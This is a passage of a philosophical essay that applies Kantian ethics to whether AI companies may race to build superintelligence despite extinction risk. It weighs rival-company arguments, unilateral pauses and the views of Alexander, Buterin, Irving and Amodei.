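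The woman with motor neurone disease has the strongest reason to reject the safer route. She may not care how long trials take, since she would gladly take a drug that had passed only Phase I, as the Right to Try Act allows. If a superintelligence could work out the cause of her illness from existing data, it might save her when nothing else would. Nobody knows whether the data are good enough. But the builders can count her life, and the lives of others who cannot wait, as a benefit of the risk, though not the lives of the many people whom safer medicine would save anyway.

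## Whether the duty still binds when others will build anyway

Suppose a company decides that no cure is worth the risk and stops, and a less careful company builds superintelligence a few months later. The farmer is then no safer than before and may be in more danger. Many people who fear the technology and still work at AI companies give this as their reason for staying.

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage. It also warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that a company can take expensive precautions, such as extra monitoring, only if it has a lead. If the leaders paused, the companies behind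 them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. The company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of it.

Amodei, by contrast, describes Anthropic's "Race to the Top" as setting an example that other companies have to follow, and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that although a company has more influence when it leads, its lead also speeds up the whole field.

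The argument about rivals assumes that only one company will launch and that the careful company can make sure it is the one. Suppose, for illustration, that a launch by the careful company has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a launch by its rival has a 30% chance. If both assumptions hold, the careful company reduces expected deaths by 1.64 billion by launching in its rival's place, and raises sick people's chance of getting their cures from 70% to 90%.

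But this works only if the company's launch replaces the rival's. If both launch and the risks are independent, the danger rises to 37%, and staying out would have been safer. So the company has to expect its own AI to prevent the rival's launch or protect people from it. It must also think the rival is unlikely to stop if it does. If the chance of that were more than two in three, stopping would be safer.

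*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if one company did so, others might well follow. It adds that governments would pay attention if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because its product might kill everyone. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts, however, that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft would oppose him and might replace him. Both could be right, since a chief executive who lost his job that way would also get governments' attention.

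### Whose duty it is

A perfect duty forbids each person from doing a certain kind of act, but does not require them to make such acts as rare as possible. Suppose a woman owes her neighbour £100. If she instead gave £50 to each of two strangers so they could settle £50 debts they would otherwise never repay, one debt would remain unpaid rather than two. Her neighbour could still demand his £100, because he lent it to her.

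If a company has a strict duty not to endanger the farmer, it can't excuse itself by saying that a rival would have endangered her anyway, just as a burglar can't excuse himself by saying that another burglar would have robbed the house.

The usual objection is that if killing is so terrible, it seems irrational to forbid one killing that would prevent five. Robert Nozick raised this puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), and some critics suspect that a person who refuses to kill the one cares more about his own innocence than about the five. The Kantian reply, which Nozick also gives, is that the one person is not there to be used to protect the others. Like Jim's villager, she would get little protection from a right that lapsed whenever killing her would save more lives. Someone who refuses to kill her is concerned for her and need not care about his own innocence.

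A critic has a further argument in the case of AI. Usually the one who dies is not among the five who live. But the farmer is among the people the careful company hopes to protect, and if the numbers above are right, her risk falls from 30% to 10%. She is like the people in the suitcases, whose prospects all improved with the push. If the only alternative were a launch by the rival, she might well agree to the lower risk.

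The company's case differs from Jim's in two ways. First, the company could ask the farmer and has not. Second, Jim did nothing to bring about Pedro's threat, whereas a company in a race helps create the danger it complains of, because its rivals are racing against it. If each company tells the farmer that the other leaves it no choice, she can reasonably tell both to stop.

### Armies and camp guards

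In his Astral Codex Ten post *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander looked for a general rule about such cases. A deontological bar is a strict prohibition that holds even when breaking it seems likely to do good. Alexander's example is assassinating an elected leader whose policies will kill thousands. The assassin may be wrong about the consequences, but even one who is right should hold back, because far more people think they can foresee such consequences than really can, and a country is stable only if all of them refuse to act on that belief.

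Alexander tentatively settles on a rule against doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down and keeping it would mean cooperating while an enemy defects. He adds the exception because a duty to act only in ways that would be good as a general law would require Ukraine to abolish its army. War would end if every country did so, but it would be disastrous for Ukraine to do it alone. He also considers a weaker rule, that nobody should be the first to break a norm that generally works. But plenty of people already spread mild misinformation online, and he still thinks it would be wrong for him to exaggerate a charity's merits on his blog. The rule he settles on lets Ukraine keep its army but forbids him to mislead his readers, since other bloggers' lies do not doom him to lose.

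He then applies this to people who support the less reckless AI companies. He thinks the norm against supporting such companies has plainly broken down, because tens of thousands of people work for them. But he notices that the same reasoning would let someone take a job as a concentration camp guard in order to be only 90% as brutal as the other guards. He suggests that refusing that job requires acting as if everyone would follow one's rule while knowing that they won't, but acting this way also seems to require Ukraine to disarm.

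He also worries that people who want to break a norm will always find signs that it has failed, as a paranoid person might after the attempts to assassinate Donald Trump. And he asks how much someone must be losing before the exception applies. If honest bloggers lost 10% of their subscribers to dishonest ones, he does not think that would justify lying, but he cannot say what loss would, or whether any would.

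Alexander seems to judge his rule too harshly in the guard's case. Refusing the job does not mean losing to an enemy who defects, so the exception in the rule's final version should not cover taking the job. Nor does it obviously cover an engineer who joins an AI company. It fits the company better, because a company that stops may lose the race.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant wrote that standing armies should disappear in time, but he allowed citizens to train to defend their country. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:307), he argued that nobody has to leave another person's possessions alone unless that person gives assurance of doing the same. This argument is close to Alexander's exception, but it concerns what people owe to those who will not cooperate. Ukraine's army fights soldiers who have invaded, whereas the prisoners in the camp have attacked nobody, so the cruelty of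 the other guards cannot release a new guard from his duties to them.

That is a reason to refuse the guard's job and keep the army, and it does not assume that everyone else will behave well. It also counts against the companies. A rival's recklessness may free a careful company from some obligation to that rival, such as sharing its research, but the farmer is not in the race and has given nobody permission to endanger her. War also endangers bystanders, and most people accept some of that danger in self-defence. They would be much less willing to accept a defence with a one in ten chance of killing every bystander in the world.

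### What the builder believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander on LessWrong, argues that the prohibition depends on what a person thinks they are doing. People object to working for a company that may cause human extinction, but not for one that uses AI to help puppies, so the post concludes that an employee breaks a strict rule only if they believe their company is likely to cause such harm. On this view, if they sincerely think the danger is tiny, critics should argue with them about the danger rather than accuse them of breaking the rule.

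This seems mostly right, because Kant's tests apply to the agent's own understanding of the situation. It helps an engineer who puts the risk at one in a billion, but not Hubinger, who puts it above 10%. It also doesn't excuse someone who has avoided thinking about the risk because the salary is good, since people who may be endangering others have to make some effort to find out.

One commenter on the post replied that a strict rule is only useful if it also binds people who believe that breaking it would be for the best. The two positions can be reconciled. A driver who unknowingly reverses over a child does not commit murder, but a driver who knows the child is there is still bound by the rule against murder, even if he thinks reversing will save two other children. Likewise, AI researchers may defend themselves by saying they did not think their work was dangerous, but if they say they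 thought it was dangerous and that their rivals were worse, they are arguing for an exception to the rule.

### Stopping alone

In *Against SURA* (autumn 2026), Alexander turned from general rules to the demand that companies stop. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that its supporters think companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect others to race on. They also think that employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on safety, and that a country that takes it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China continues.

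Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. But he doubts it will happen, and thinks a large share of humanity's chances depends on the fallback, Plan C. In Plan C, the more careful companies stay ahead and try to make their AI safe. As Mowshowitz describes the argument, this plan becomes much less likely to work if those companies stop and their most worried employees leave.

A Kantian would separate SURA's demand to stop from its demand to raise awareness. If building superintelligence breaches a perfect duty, then stopping is strictly required, and any individual can do it. Altman may be unable to close OpenAI, but he can resign. Raising awareness is a way of helping people, which leaves room for choice, so an engineer who quits and says nothing in public has not necessarily breached a strict duty. The demand that safety researchers quit is harder to defend. They resemble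 a doctor who treats prisoners in a camp. She is not doing what the guards do, although she may have to leave if the commandant uses her presence to keep the camp running.

Mowshowitz agrees with more of Alexander's argument than the title of his reply suggests. He accepts that a worldwide pause may well fail and that the fallback matters, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable calls for companies to stop would probably help even the fallback, though he is unsure. He adds that the case for stopping would not fail even if alignment under Plan C were feasible, racing were not evil in itself, and quitting did little to raise awareness.

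Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander attacks a weak version of a unilateral pause, and says that Alexander admits this deep into his post. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

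This greatly weakens the argument about rivals, because the company does not give up the race for good. It could still lose part of its lead, which worries Decker. A three-month pause might use up half of a six-month lead, but the company would learn whether its rivals were willing to stop, which it otherwise has to guess. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause once others do is easier to get from a company. The company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing and would do next, which companies seldom do.

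The American pause that Lifland wants is conditional too. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume development, but as slowly as it could without losing.

Anthropic has already shown that a leading company can give up some speed without waiting for its rivals. It has agreed to try a 14-day version of the waiting period that Amodei recommends, and to delay a large training run by six weeks. Both steps would gain little time. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the delayed run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

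Irving's pause does not satisfy a strict duty, however. If it is wrong to impose a 10% risk of extinction, it is still wrong after three months in which nobody else has stopped. Someone who accepts the duty can support the pause to persuade others, but would have to object when training resumed.

### The Golden Rule and the doomsday device

At the end of November, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought Kant into the argument by name in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). He says he has admired Alexander since his teens, above all for the moral idea that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He traces this idea to the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, and thinks Plan C is its exact opposite.

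In Buterin's account, the careful companies first race to increase their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves and work on making one system safe. They release it at the last possible moment before the others catch up. Buterin thinks this plan is in practice the same as the cruder slogan that America must win. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous, that we are the good people, and that we should therefore build it first.

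Buterin draws on Alexander's distinction between honest debate, which helps whoever is right, and violence, which works as well for bad people as for good ones. Racing is like violence because a careless company can do it too. Buterin also suspects that in most conflicts both sides have good reason to believe they are right.

The history of the industry supports him. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google to develop AI safely. Some of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted more emphasis on safety. Each group may have been right about the company it was worried about, but the result was more companies competing to build AI. Alexander's own remark about assassins applies here, because more people will think they are the careful ones than really are.

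*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length Alexander's reply on X. Alexander's first choice is still a pause that everyone joins, including governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he does not think the better side should surrender. He thinks both American parties lie constantly, but he supports the Democrats and would not want their candidates to drop out and hand the election to the Republicans. He would not ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert, or a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. He hates X but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people.

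Pace also imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second militia arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward the second militia. In another example, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to threaten human extinction, one of them only to stop the other from getting there first. Finally, he imagines working for an AI safety company that decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one.

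The militia and nuclear race analogies improve on Alexander's by including bystanders who did not choose the contest. But Pace asks what a government should do when it can stop both sides, and Alexander also wants governments to stop both sides. Alexander disagrees with Buterin about what to do when no government will. The doomsday company analogy addresses that case, but nobody would want a doomsday device even if it worked as intended, whereas superintelligence might cure the woman with motor neurone disease.

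Alexander's nuclear example is also flawed. A country keeps nuclear weapons to deter its enemies with the threat of retaliation, and hopes never to use them, whereas a company builds superintelligence in order to launch it. The launch may kill everyone, including the company's own staff.

### Two maxims for a developer

Kant's universal-law test gives different answers depending on how one describes what a developer is doing.

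The first maxim is to build an AI that may well kill everyone, without asking them, whenever the expected benefits are large. If all developers acted on it, they would probably destroy the cures they were after, as Häggström's calculation about repeated releases suggests. A liar's plan also fails once everyone adopts it, but that failure is certain, whereas the developers might be lucky, or the first successful launch might make the later ones safe or unnecessary. So the maxim does not clearly produce a contradiction in conception.

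The same difficulty arises for killing in general, which does not depend on any shared practice that widespread killing would destroy. Herman argues in her work on violence that maxims of killing fail as contradictions in the will. People with plans of their own cannot will a world in which any stranger may risk their lives without asking them. That seems a good reason to reject the developer's maxim. But Kant uses this kind of contradiction to identify wide duties, so the test shows that the developer acts wrongly but not that the duty is strict. To show that it is strict, the objector still has to rely on the right of the people in danger.

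A developer might adopt the maxim of building dangerous AI only if others will. If every developer followed it, they could all wait for someone else to start, and nobody would build. That outcome involves no contradiction, and almost anyone who fears AI could gladly will it. But the maxim is also consistent with a world in which everyone builds because everyone else does.

Even if a policy of building only after others do passes Kant's universal law test, that proves very little. A man might resolve to burn down his whole street, but only if a neighbour burns down a house first. If everyone followed this policy, there would be no fires, but that does not justify him in burning the street once someone else has lit the first one. A developer's promise not to go first is admirable, but it does not settle what he may do after others have.

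One can test the maxim again with the rivals included in its circumstances. The developer's maxim is then to build because others are building, in order to finish before anyone less careful does. If every developer acted on it, they could not all finish first, and each would make the race more dangerous for the rest. This too falls short of proof, because a woman who shops early to avoid the crowds would also fail if everyone copied her, and she does nothing wrong. But unlike her shopping, which endangers nobody, the race endangers people who are not in it.

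Anyone who sincerely holds the conditional maxim is committed to offering publicly to stop if their rivals do, letting inspectors check that they have stopped, and trying to find out whether the rivals would accept. Irving's pause is one way of doing this. Alexander, whose first choice is a pause for everyone, could hold the maxim consistently.

It fits Amodei less well. He thinks a pause is undesirable as well as infeasible, so he would presumably keep building, at a careful pace, even if every rival stopped. He also says that Anthropic would stop if he lost faith in safe AI, and he makes no exception for the case where others continue. His decision to build therefore seems to depend less on his rivals than on the cures he hopes for and his belief that careful work can make the risk very small.
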